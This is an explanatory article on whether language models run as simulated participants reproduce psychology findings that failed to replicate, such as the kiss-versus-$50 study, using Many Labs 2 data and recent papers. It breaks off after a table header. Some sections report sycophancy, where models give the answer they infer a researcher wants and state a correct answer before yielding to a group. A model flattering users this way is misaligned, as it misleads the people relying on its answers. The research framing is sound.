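# Do language models reproduce psychology findings that failed to replicate?

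## Failed replications and simulated participants

Researchers in psychology and computer science now run experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model the scenario and question that people received in a published study, record its answer, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. They treat the answers from each run as those of one person, called a *simulated participant*. The method is fast and cheap, and researchers have used it to study moral judgment, economic games and political opinion. But when other teams repeat published psychology studies on new people, roughly half of the findings do not reappear. Models learn from text that includes those findings, so a model could show an effect that people do not.

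A small experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) illustrates the difficulty. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, they asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When the chance of getting the chosen prize was only 1%, 70% did. Standard theories of choice rule out this reversal because they multiply the value of a prize by a weight that depends only on its probability. Both prizes here have the same probability, so the weights cancel out. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the weight also depends on the prize. If a prize stirs strong feeling, going from no chance to a slight chance raises the weight a lot, and further improvements in the odds raise it only a little.

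Seventeen years later, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of offering the same choice to 7,218 people. This time 47% chose the kiss when the chance was 1% and 51% chose it when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists only this attempt.

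Suppose a language model chooses the kiss in 70% of runs when the chance of getting it is 1%, and in 35% of runs when it is certain. This matches a published result, but thousands of real people did not choose this way, so the model most likely picked up the pattern from what people have written about the study. Failed findings can therefore, at least in principle, separate the influence of the literature from that of people's actual behavior. When a finding holds up, the two agree, so a model could have picked up the effect from either.

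### Significance, effect size and null results

Each of these experiments compares two conditions, and the difference in answers between them is the *treatment effect*. This effect was 35 percentage points in the original kiss study and −4 in the replication.

Two small groups can differ by luck alone. Researchers usually guard against this with the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the conditions had no effect. By convention, they call a result *statistically significant* when p is below .05. The original kiss result narrowly met this threshold, with p = .027. The reported figures are consistent with two groups of 20, with 14 people choosing the kiss in one and 7 in the other. If one of those 14 had taken the money instead, the same test would have given p = .058.

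Significance depends on the number of participants as well as on the size of the difference, so researchers also report an *effect size*. The usual one in this literature is Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the mean answers in the two conditions. SD is the standard deviation of the answers pooled across both conditions, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean of its condition.

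In one item from Many Labs 2, participants read about a water shortage and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted others to save water. The text called everyone involved either "consumers" or "individuals". In the original study, with 77 people, the means were 4.08 for "consumers" and 5.33 for "individuals". The pooled SD was about 1.44, so the means differed by 0.87 SDs (d = 0.87). In the replication, with 6,608 people, the means were 3.92 and 4.10 and the SD was about 1.45, so d = 0.12. The difference was still significant (p < .000001), and Klein and colleagues counted the finding as replicated, though the effect was about a seventh of its original size. When participants choose between two options, as in the kiss item, researchers convert the percentages to the same scale. For that item, d was 0.74 in the original and −0.08 in the replication.

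A *null result* is a test that finds no statistically significant effect. How much we can learn from one depends on the sample size. In one original study, 27 people copied out a story about either helping or sabotaging a co-worker, and those who copied the sabotage story then rated cleaning products as more desirable (d = 1.02). We would have learned very little from a null result in another 27 people, but the replication had 7,001 participants, and the two groups gave the same mean rating, 3.95. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.05 to 0.04, so it included only effects too small to matter.

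The kiss replication found a significant difference in the opposite direction from the original (p = .002), so it was not strictly a null result. The reversal deserves little weight, because a difference of four percentage points reaches significance only in a very large sample, and 95% of the separate samples that made up the total showed no significant difference in either direction.

### How false effects get into print

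Imagine that 100 teams test an effect that does not exist. With the significance threshold at .05, about five of them will get a significant result by luck. If only those five publish their results, readers will find five studies in favour of the effect and none against it, a distortion called publication bias. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a large replication project published in *Nature* in April 2026, found a direct sign of this bias. In a sample of 200 social science papers, 89.6% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant.

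Small samples also exaggerate real effects. With 20 people in each group, a difference in ratings has to reach about d = 0.64 before a standard test gives p < .05. A true effect of 0.2 can therefore reach significance in such a study only if the study overestimates it at least threefold. Anyone who repeats the study with thousands of people should expect a smaller effect, even if nobody did anything wrong.

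Flexible analysis, often called p-hacking, also produces false positives. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one is significant has a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵), while a reader would assume 5%. Dropping participants or collecting more data until the result is significant similarly raises the false positive rate, and the published paper may not show that any of this happened.

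Klein and colleagues mention all of these as possible reasons for failed replications, but their project, Many Labs 2, did not test them, so its results don't show which, if any, produced the original kiss result.

### What Many Labs 2 did

Many Labs 2 matters here because researchers have since given its items to language models, and it provides an unusually good record of how people answer them. The team collected more than 100 nominations and chose 28 findings, old and new, with studies short enough to run in a web browser. They asked the original authors for materials and advice, put the protocols through peer review, and registered the design before collecting data. Laboratories ran the studies on 125 samples, totaling 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Each sample completed about half of the studies. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 22 or 23.

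A replication counted as successful if the effect was significant and in the original direction. By that rule 15 of the 28 findings (54%) replicated. The median effect size fell from d = 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Seven effects came out larger than before and 21 smaller, and nine pointed the opposite way. A few of the items, several of them about moral judgment, show how wide the spread was:

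| Finding | People in original | Original d | People in replication | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People see a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one | 78 | 1.45 | 7,982 | 1.75 |
| People accept diverting a train that kills one to save five, but not pushing a man in front of it | 2,646 | 2.50 | 6,842 | 1.35 |
| People hold a man who hurts a baby more responsible than a baby who hurts a man | 69 | 0.80 | 8,002 | 0.95 |
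| People trust others less when the text calls them "consumers" | 77 | 0.87 | 6,608 | 0.12 |
| Copying out a story of wrongdoing makes cleaning products more desirable | 27 | 1.02 | 7,001 | 0.00 |
| People prefer a kiss to $50 more often at a 1% chance | 40 | 0.74 | 7,218 | −0.08 |

Findings from small original samples could still replicate. The study of the man and the baby had 69 people, and its effect was stronger the second time.

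Klein and colleagues point out that the 28 findings are not a random sample of psychology, so the 54% is a poor guide to the whole field. The *Nature* project is a better guide. Its researchers drew papers published between 2009 and 2018 at random from 54 journals in the social and behavioural sciences, though which replications they completed also depended on what was feasible. They retested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation (which runs from −1 to 1), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

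These rates depend on how success is defined. The same project applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, which is hard to satisfy when published effects are inflated. The highest comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so the original result counts towards its own replication. "About half" is a fair summary under the usual criterion, a significant effect in the same direction as the original. That criterion matters most here because Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) applied it to simulated participants in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*.

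### Why "failed" does not mean "false"

From here on, a *non-replicable finding* means a published effect that did not appear, or appeared reversed, when researchers repeated the study on new people. The term does not imply any particular reason for the difference between the two studies.

A failed replication may have missed a real effect. The statistics blog Replication Index works through an extreme case in which every study in a field tests a real effect but has only a 10% chance of detecting it. About a quarter of the replications would then point the wrong way because of noise alone. This is a serious worry for small replications, but less so for Many Labs 2, where each item had thousands of participants. For the kiss item, the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to −0.03, far below the original effect of 0.74.

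Another possible explanation is that the original study and the replication sampled different populations. In one Many Labs 2 study, participants placed a rich or a poor person on the map of an invented city. Americans put the rich person further north and people in Hong Kong put the rich person further south, in line with where wealthy people live in each place. Averaging the two groups would hide two real effects. Klein and colleagues looked for this kind of variation across all 28 effects and found little. The results depended greatly on which effect was tested and hardly at all on which sample was used. The effects that did vary between samples were mostly large ones that had replicated anyway.

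Change over time is harder to rule out as the reason a replication failed. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice tests a slightly different claim. Attitudes shift, and people learn about famous experiments. More than half of those who answered the train dilemma in Many Labs 2 said they already knew it, and the effect was somewhat weaker among them (d = 1.20 against 1.47). Comparing samples from many countries does not help, because all of them date from the same few years. If people in 2001 did choose kisses the way Rottenstreich and Hsee reported, and later stopped, Many Labs 2 would have produced the same results.

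Luck is the simpler explanation for the kiss result, which came from 40 participants and depended on one person's choice. For other items, particularly those about social attitudes, a change over time is more plausible. Such changes matter for language models because their training text spans decades. A model that shows an outdated effect may be reproducing how people once responded, which is a different fault from repeating an erroneous published finding.

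### What a language model does with a survey question

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, adjusting it until its predictions come close to what the writers put next. The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered the training data. A model with a cutoff well after 2018 may have been trained on both the kiss study and its failed replication.

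After this training alone, a model tends to continue a question with more questions, or with whatever else usually follows one on a web page. Developers therefore give it *instruction tuning*, further training on requests paired with suitable answers. Most models in these experiments have had it. Saynova and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models. They warn that such models have typically also been trained on human ratings of their answers, which may overwrite moral and social views present in the original training text. A chatbot's answer to a moral question therefore partly reflects what its developers rewarded.

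The setting that controls how much the answers vary from run to run is the *temperature*, T. If the model gives each possible token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of drawing that token is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at T = 1 a model chooses the kiss in 60% of runs and the money in 40% in one condition, and that these proportions are reversed in the other. The treatment effect is then 20 percentage points. At T = 0.1, the same scores give about 98% and 2% in the first condition and the reverse in the second, so changing only the temperature raises the effect to about 97 points.

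Cohen's d has the same problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which becomes tiny at low temperature. Saynova and colleagues found a d of 21.6 in one low-temperature run, while the largest in Many Labs 2, including the original studies, was 2.50. If every answer is the same, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

### Three possible outcomes

When researchers give a model an item that failed to replicate, its answers can fall out in three ways.

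Simulated participants may reproduce the published results. If so, on the kiss item, the model would choose the kiss much more often when the chance of winning is 1% than when the prize is certain, as the 40 people did in 2001.

The model's answers may match those of people in Many Labs 2, with about half of the runs choosing the kiss in each condition and almost no difference between the two. Anyone hoping to use simulated participants would want this result, but it does not prove that the model has captured how people choose. The model could give the same answers simply because it was trained on text that reports the failed replication.

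The model may also do something the human participants did not, such as show a large effect in the reverse direction, refuse to discuss kissing, or take the $50 in every run. If it always takes the money, there is no treatment effect, so a researcher who checked only for significance would record a failed replication and wrongly conclude that the model and people agree, even though about half of the people took the kiss.

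## How an experiment on people is run on a language model

To run a study on a language model, a researcher has to turn everything the participants saw and did into text. Joshua Knobe's study of side effects is a good example because it was already little more than a text. In 2003 Knobe, a philosopher, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories about the chairman of a company. In both, the chairman approves a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also affect the environment. The programme harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other. Of those who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said he had helped it intentionally.

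Klein and colleagues replicated the effect in nearly 8,000 people, so the item can illustrate the method but can't be used to test whether a model has learned a false finding.

### From a paper to a prompt

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Knobe's study and 11 others in *HumanStudy-Bench* so that researchers can run them on any model. They chose the 12 from about 100 candidates. Each paper had to give the full materials and a clear statistical test, and the study had to work without special equipment or physiological measurements. They also chose only classic effects that had replicated well, so the collection has reliable human results for comparison but no findings that failed to replicate. A language model extracted the conditions, questions and tests from each paper, and people checked the output.

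A prompt for the harm condition might look like this, with Knobe's story in paraphrase:

> You are taking part in a psychology study. You are a 34-year-old woman with a college degree.
>
> A vice-president brings the chairman of the board a plan for a new programme. It would raise profits, he explains, and it would also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he has no interest in the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed.
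>
> Did the chairman harm the environment intentionally? Reply with one letter and nothing else.
>
> A: Yes
> B: No

In the help condition, "harm" becomes "help" and "harmed" becomes "helped". Everything else stays the same, so any difference in the answers must come from those words or from chance.

The opening lines of the prompt describe the person whose answers the model should produce. Without them, every run starts from the same text, and the answers differ only because the program draws tokens at random. A thousand such runs measure the model's probabilities precisely, but they lack the differences found among a thousand people. Liu and colleagues compared four versions: no description, an instruction to answer as a human participant, a profile with details such as age and gender, and the same profile with a short life story added. The profile brought the results closer to the human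 ones than no description did for nine of ten models, though the average gain was small. Adding the life story improved the match for some models and worsened it for others.

Researchers start a new conversation for each run, so the model sees only one of the two stories, as each of Knobe's participants did. If both stories appeared in one conversation, the model would have its first answer in context when it gave the second, and the contrast between harm and help would be obvious.

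The last lines of the prompt restrict the answer so that a program can count it. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran items from Many Labs 2 on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They put format instructions before the question and a checklist after it, then discarded any answer that was not one of the options. The order of the options can greatly affect the answers. When they asked how much praise the chairman deserved for the helpful side effect, the model answered "a lot of praise" in over 99% of runs with the options in one order, and "no praise" in 96% of runs with the order reversed.

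Results also depend on the model. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports no strong Knobe effect in the base models it tested, which have had only their initial training on text, and a significantly larger effect in the fine-tuned versions. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a guide for psychologists, recommends comparing several models, with and without fine-tuning, and recording each one's training cutoff.

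### Counting and testing the answers

The researcher then analyses the answers as the original study did. For two percentages, a common choice is the chi-squared test. Knobe had 39 people in each group, so 82% and 23% correspond to 32 and 9 people answering yes, and 7 and 30 answering no:

χ² = 78 × (32 × 30 − 7 × 9)² / (39 × 39 × 41 × 37) ≈ 27.2

The 41 and 37 are the total numbers of yes and no answers. A result above 3.84 is significant at the .05 level. The model's counts go through the same formula.

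Extra runs cost very little, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using as many runs as the original study had participants. Park and colleagues used about 1,000 runs per study, and with samples that large the effect size is more informative than the p-value.

To compare the model with people, Liu and colleagues convert each test result into the probability that the effect exists, starting from even odds. If this probability is πₕ for the human data and πₐ for the model's answers, the agreement score is

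A = πₕπₐ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₐ)

If the human evidence is strong (πₕ = 0.99) and the model's is weak (πₐ = 0.10), the score A is about 0.11. The full version also gives a score near zero when the model shows the opposite effect.

Four models averaged 0.97 on Knobe's study. Rewording the materials, or replacing names with generic descriptions, lowered the average only to 0.92. But across all 12 studies and ten models, the average was 0.40, even though all the human effects were well established. Knobe's item is an easy case, so success on it is a poor guide to how the method performs on other studies.

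### Turing Experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) is an early full account of the method. It calls the simulations "Turing Experiments". A machine in Alan Turing's imitation game has to pass for one person, while a model in a Turing Experiment has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample. Aher and colleagues posted the first version in August 2022, and the models they used are long out of date. Their numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems they ran into still arise.

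The simulated participants were described only by a title, such as Mr. or Ms., and a surname, but even the title affected the answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. With the largest model tested on this game, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Studies of people have also found gender differences, but not consistently, so it is hard to say whether the model reproduced real behaviour or a stereotype.

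For questions with fixed options, Aher and colleagues read the model's probabilities instead of drawing thousands of answers. If "accept" has probability 0.60 and "reject" 0.38, the remaining 0.02 belongs to invalid replies. The *validity rate* is then 0.98, and the acceptance rate is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 61%. They reworded their prompts until the validity rate was close to 1 and only then tested the hypothesis, so that they could fix unclear prompts without steering the result.

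Their most elaborate simulation was of Stanley Milgram's obedience study. In 1963 Milgram reported that 26 of 40 people followed orders to give all 30 of what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a "learner", who was actually an actor. In the simulation, a program kept a written record of the session and added the learner's mistakes and the experimenter's orders. The model wrote what the participant did next, and the program used further prompts to classify this as giving the shock, refusing, or ending the session. After a refusal, the program added one of four stock replies urging the participant to go on. Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 gave every shock. Of the 25 who stopped early, 23 did so after the learner had started pounding on the wall at 300 volts.

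The models had almost certainly trained on descriptions of Milgram's study, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. They told participants that they were helping to find out which voices keep drivers awake, and that they had to "submerge" a driver in response to dangerous driving. Again, 75 participants kept obeying after the victim stopped responding and 25 stopped early. The result makes it unlikely that the model was repeating memorised sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't following a memorised plot, because the new scenario kept the authority figure, the 30 steps and the victim who goes silent. Aher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance.

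Aher and colleagues also asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions, such as the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C. In an earlier study of people, guesses for aluminium varied widely, with a median of 240°C. When the participants were simulated with text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that Park and colleagues also used, most of them gave exactly the right answer to each of ten such questions. Aher and colleagues called this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. They suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it, since an older model without that training gave widely scattered answers. This accuracy is useful in an assistant but is a problem in an experiment on how people guess, which needs participants who don't know the answer.

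### What text cannot carry over

Park and colleagues excluded 14 of the 28 Many Labs 2 studies before collecting any data. Some of these used pictures, handwriting or changes of font, and others compared national samples. One excluded study had people copy out a story of wrongdoing and then rate cleaning products. Models that accept images could now handle some of the picture studies, but other kinds of study have no obvious equivalent for a language model.

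Many of the findings that failed to replicate are about *priming*, where a cue is supposed to influence a person's later judgment without the person connecting the two. Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after washing their hands. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the study in 2014 and found no such effect. Other experiments exposed people to a foul smell before asking for moral judgments. A language model has no hands to wash and no sense of smell. A researcher can add "you have just washed your hands" to the prompt, but this tests how the model responds to a sentence about washing.

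Reaction times lose their meaning for a similar reason. Psychologists use them as a sign of hesitation or of how closely two ideas are linked in the mind, but a model's response time depends on the hardware and the length of the reply. Money also loses its meaning. In one of the studies that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, people who divided real cash gave away less than people who divided imaginary cash. Nobody gets paid in the simulation, so the cash is imaginary in both conditions.

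As a result, researchers have mostly not tested models on many of the best-known findings in moral psychology that failed to replicate. The failed findings they can test come mainly from written scenarios and questionnaires, and models might respond to these differently than to a bodily cue described in words.

### Rewriting the prompt until an effect appears

Suppose a researcher converts the foul-smell experiment into a text prompt. The first version mentions the smell in passing, and the model's moral ratings do not change. The researcher then moves the mention of the smell next to the question, calls the smell revolting, and tells the model to consider how it affects the participant's judgment. With these changes, the model's ratings become harsher.

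The original claim was that a smell can influence people who don't connect it with the question. The final prompt makes the connection for the model, so harsher ratings show only that the model can follow a strong hint. Psychologists call such hints *demand characteristics* and try to avoid them because participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

The first prompt is not clearly right either. A real smell fills the room for the whole session, while a passing mention may barely affect a model's answer. Nobody knows how much emphasis in a prompt would match a given smell, so a null result from the first prompt would be weak evidence against the effect in the model.

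Repeated rewriting can also become a form of p-hacking, since each new version is another chance of a false positive. Aher and colleagues prevented this by settling the wording before looking at the effect. Lin recommends deliberately varying the wording to see how much the result depends on it. When Liu and colleagues reworded the participant description and instructions without changing their content, the agreement score changed by at most 9 percentage points, though they checked only two models on two studies. Making the cue more prominent differs from rewording because it changes the treatment itself.

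### Simulating answers and forecasting results

A researcher could also describe both of Knobe's stories in one prompt and ask what percentage of people in each group would say yes. A reply such as "80% and 25%" would be a *forecast*. In a simulation, the model gives one participant's answer at a time, and the researcher counts the answers to get the percentages.

Memory of a published study can help a model with both forecasting and simulation, but it helps more directly with forecasting. The forecasting prompt contains both conditions, which reveals the comparison, and a model trained on Knobe's paper could repeat the published figures. In a simulation, each condition is in a separate prompt, and the model has to answer the two differently to reproduce the effect.

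Liu and colleagues found signs that a model can recognise a study and still simulate it poorly, or the reverse. They asked two models to name the source of the materials. DeepSeek V3.2 identified a well-known game about trust in 95% of runs, but its agreement score on that study was 0.29. GPT-OSS-120b identified Knobe's study in 5% of runs, and its agreement score was almost 1. This is a small test, and a model that cannot name a study may still have learned from text about it.

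They also argue that asking a model a single question cannot recover results that depend on many individual answers, such as differences between subgroups. This is a good reason to simulate participants in a new study, but the subgroup results of a published study may be in the training data, and the model could output them without simulating anyone. The same model might correctly answer that the kiss effect failed to replicate in 2018 and still reproduce the percentages from 2001 when run as a simulated participant.

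## How a false finding could get into a model's answers

There are at least four reasons a model could show an effect that people do not. It may have learned the published result. The effect may fit an intuition common in ordinary writing, so that the model would produce it even if nobody had studied it. The prompt's wording may reveal what the experimenter expects. Or a change to one detail may lead the model to assume that other details changed too. Several of these can affect the same item, and the answers alone won't show which did. But the four explanations lead to different results when researchers reword an item or use a study too new to be in the training data.

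### Recalling the published result

A model could produce the kiss effect from recall only if its training data included text about the 2001 study and the prompt resembled that text closely enough to shift the model's predictions. The shift would have to be towards the kiss when the chance of winning is 1% and towards the money when the prize is certain. A vague association between a low chance of winning and choosing the kiss would be enough, even if the model hadn't stored the figures 70% and 35%.

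*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment to test for recall. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People follow the group in roughly 37% of these trials. Bose's prompts either called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or presented it as a routine group task. The model had to match either lines or strings of invented symbols.

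GPT-OSS-120b never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83% of trials with lines and 39% of trials with symbols. In some of these answers, the model gave the correct length and then went along with the group.

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two of Meta's Llama models. But when Bose also described the participant as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, the larger Llama model conformed in 46% of trials with lines and 4% of trials with symbols. We would expect a drop that steep if the model had learned about this particular experiment, but it could also mean that the model performs poorly on unfamiliar material in general. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot simulate people in scenarios too far from their training data. If that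 is right, even a real human tendency would disappear from the model's answers when symbols replaced the lines.

The label "Asch conformity experiment" is also a problem, because a model that had learned nothing about Asch could still treat the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose suggests giving the task the wrong label to test whether the behaviour comes from what the model learned about Asch or from the word itself, but did not run that test. The experiment shows that a label can bring out textbook behaviour, but the Asch effect is real in people, so it is still a guess that a label would do the same for a false finding.

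In a small recognition test, Liu and colleagues found no link between whether models could name a study and whether they reproduced it. They conclude that memorisation does not explain their results. They add that any memorisation would have raised the models' scores, making the gap between models and people look smaller than it is.

That last argument works because they chose effects that replicate well. If a finding had failed to replicate, memorising the original result would pull the model's answers away from what people do. They also acknowledge that their reworded versions kept each task's structure, quantities and answer options, so a model could still have recognised the study.

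A stricter test replaces the stories altogether. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses new stories, based on a study of when people think someone has broken a rule, that went online only after the models' training cutoffs. If a model treats the new stories like the old ones, it cannot be repeating memorised answers to them, but it could still be applying a general pattern it learned from descriptions of the original study.

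### Sharing the intuition behind the study

Researchers get their hypotheses partly from the culture around them. An idea that sounds right is easier to think of, and reviewers and readers may accept it on weaker evidence. The same idea appears in novels, proverbs and advice columns, and a model trained on those will give high probability to answers that fit it. The model's answers then agree with the published finding because both draw on the same culture, even if the study was not in the model's training data.

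One study found that copying out a story of wrongdoing made cleaning products more desirable, but the finding failed to replicate. A model could learn to connect guilt with soap without being trained on the study, because other text makes the same connection. Lady Macbeth tries to wash imaginary blood from her hands, and people speak of dirty money and a clean conscience.

A model may also reproduce a false finding because it matches intuitions that people share and express in ordinary writing, but this is conjecture. Researchers could test it by describing studies that failed to replicate to people who have never heard of them and asking them to guess the results. If shared intuition is at work, the false effects that models show should be the ones that people guess easily. This could not explain every failed finding, because some became famous for being surprising, and ordinary writing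 gives a model little reason to reproduce a claim that most people find odd.

Some indirect support comes from recent, less famous research. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas*, Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues (2024) simulated 45 experiments from papers published in the *Journal of Marketing* between January 2023 and May 2024. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reproduced 76% of the 111 main effects. The studies were too new to have spent years in textbooks, so fame is unlikely to explain the matches. But a model that predicted people well would have done the same. The researchers also compared the model's results with the original ones, so the study can't show whether any of the matching effects were false. Yeykelis works for a company in this business, which is another reason to want an independent check.

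### Guessing the hypothesis

Every experimental prompt contains details included to test something. A model could use these details to infer the study's purpose, work out which answer would support the hypothesis, and give that answer, even if the study is unpublished.

A model that has guessed the expected answer might give it for two reasons. The first is that published accounts of experiments mostly report results that support the hypothesis, so a description of an experiment is usually followed by such a result. The second is that instruction tuning may have rewarded the model for pleasing the user, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in favour of simulated participants in *Position*, but they list sycophancy as one of five main obstacles. They suggest it might explain why GPT-4 was more trusting than people in one study and became even more so when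 told that it needed to trust the other player. They report that none of the simulation studies they reviewed discussed sycophancy explicitly, so its role in these experiments is largely untested.

The evidence that models can guess an experiment's purpose is better. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) audits 576 simulation studies, most of which involve several interacting agents run by models. The researchers gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each study and asked them to infer its goal. The models were right in 65% of cases overall, with about 84% for bargaining and other strategic games but only 48% for studies of social cognition, the category that includes cognitive biases and stereotypes.

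An earlier round with older models gave 51%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. However, the earlier round covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

A model that can name the goal when asked may not act on it. One of the audit's own experiments comes closer to testing whether models do. It repeated a simulation of Fritz Heider's balance theory, which holds that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the agents received an explicit list of who liked whom, 61% of the final states were balanced, and the models' written reasoning often cited Heider's theory. When the agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, 34% of the final states were balanced.

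Conversation alone made almost no difference. The drop came after the researchers also gave the agents varied backgrounds and disguised the theory. This is good evidence that recognising the purpose can change behaviour, but the disguise also made the relationships harder to follow, which may explain some of the drop.

Researchers sometimes write the expected effect into the prompt. In a simulation of how fake news spreads, the original prompt included an instruction for agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. After the researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

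In a typical moral psychology item, the model sees one condition and has to guess the other. Knowing the topic is also not enough to guess the direction of the effect. The phrase "a 1% chance of a kiss" might suggest a study of how people handle probability, but not whether low odds should make the kiss more or less attractive. The audit did not ask models to predict the direction of an effect, so its 65% probably overstates how often a model could produce an effect by guessing.

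### Assuming that other details changed

When researchers randomly assign people to conditions, the participants already have incomes, habits and memories, which are similar on average across the groups. A prompt specifies only some of a simulated participant's traits, and the model fills in the rest. If it fills them in differently in each condition, the treatment is no longer the only difference between the groups.

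Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this with groceries in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o mini the current prices of 40 products, varying each from zero to twice its normal price, and asked what the customer had paid last time. As the current price rose, so did the model's answers for the past price, the price of a rival product, and the number of days until the product expired.

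These are sensible guesses about real shops, where an expensive drink is likely to sit beside other expensive drinks. They are mistakes in an experiment, because changing today's price cannot alter what someone paid last month. The simulated purchases were also wrong. When Gui and Toubia surveyed 991 people, fewer said they would buy as prices rose, but the model's simulated customers bought more as the price rose from zero, then less as it rose further.

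In a properly randomised experiment, the treatment effect is

effect = Σᵤ [E(Y | t = 1, u) − E(Y | t = 0, u)] P(u)

Y is the answer, t is the condition and u stands for the unstated details. E(Y | t, u) is the average answer for a given condition and set of details. Both conditions use the same P(u), the probability of those details. In the simulation, the probability depends on the condition:

simulated effect = Σᵤ E(Y | t = 1, u) P(u | t = 1) − Σᵤ E(Y | t = 0, u) P(u | t = 0)

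This can produce a spurious effect. For example, the text of the water shortage item calls everyone either "consumers" or "individuals". Suppose a model's average trust rating is 3.5 when it treats the others as businesses and 4.5 when it treats them as households, whichever word the text uses. Suppose also that it treats them as businesses in 90% of runs with "consumers" and 10% of runs with "individuals". The average ratings are then 3.6 and 4.4. With the standard deviation from Many Labs 2, that gives d = 0.55, compared with 0.12 in people, even though the word makes no difference among runs in which the model treats the others the same way.

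These numbers are invented. People also fill in missing details, and someone reading "consumers" may also picture businesses. The simulation will be right if people do this as much as the model does, but wrong if the model's assumptions differ from theirs. Such an error can go in either direction and has no particular connection to what the original study reported. Gui and Toubia tested prices, so we can only conjecture that such errors explain any of the failed psychology findings that models reproduce.

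Stating the missing details can help, but it can also introduce new errors. Adding age, income and similar facts improved the simulated demand curve but did not fully correct it. When Gui and Toubia also specified the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all compare prices so strictly. In another test, adding facts about each person reduced the model's errors at first, then increased them as the list grew longer.

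Gui and Toubia therefore recommend describing the experiment's design to the model. In their prompt, they tell the model that it is an expert predicting customer behaviour, that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

Describing the experiment's design to the model seems a good solution for a study of grocery prices. It is risky for a published psychology experiment because it tells the model what the hypothesis is about and makes the study easier to recognise, so the model can more easily guess or recall the result. Hiding the design, however, risks unstated differences between conditions.

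### When the model has also learned that the effect failed

The training text can also include failed replications, news reports about the replication crisis, and blog posts attacking particular studies. These should make a model less likely to repeat the original finding.

Whether a model reproduces a failed finding may depend on the prompt. A question about whether the kiss effect is real resembles text that discusses failed replications. A prompt that offers the model a kiss or $50 looks more like the original experiment's materials, and descriptions of those materials often include the original result. This would explain how a model's answers could state that the effect failed to replicate and still show it in a simulation. The explanation is conjecture, but one could test it by giving one model the same failed findings in both forms and comparing the answers.

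The closest evidence comes from Gui and Toubia's grocery study. When GPT-4o mini answered as a customer, its purchase probabilities differed from those of real people by 0.53 on average. When it predicted people's purchases as an expert who knew the study's design, the difference was 0.40. This fits the idea that role-playing leaves some of the model's knowledge unused. But the expert prompt both changed the model's role and gave it extra information, and either could have caused the improvement. Anthis and colleagues also recommend asking for expert predictions, to reduce sycophancy.

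Bose's conformity test gives a more direct example of a model producing the right answer and then setting it aside for the role. But that answer was about the length of a line, and the result may not extend to knowledge of a failed replication.

### How to tell the routes apart

The table sets out what should happen if only one route is at work.

| Route | Famous and obscure studies | Reworded or new items | Studies after the training cutoff | Effects that failed |
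|---|---|---|---|---|
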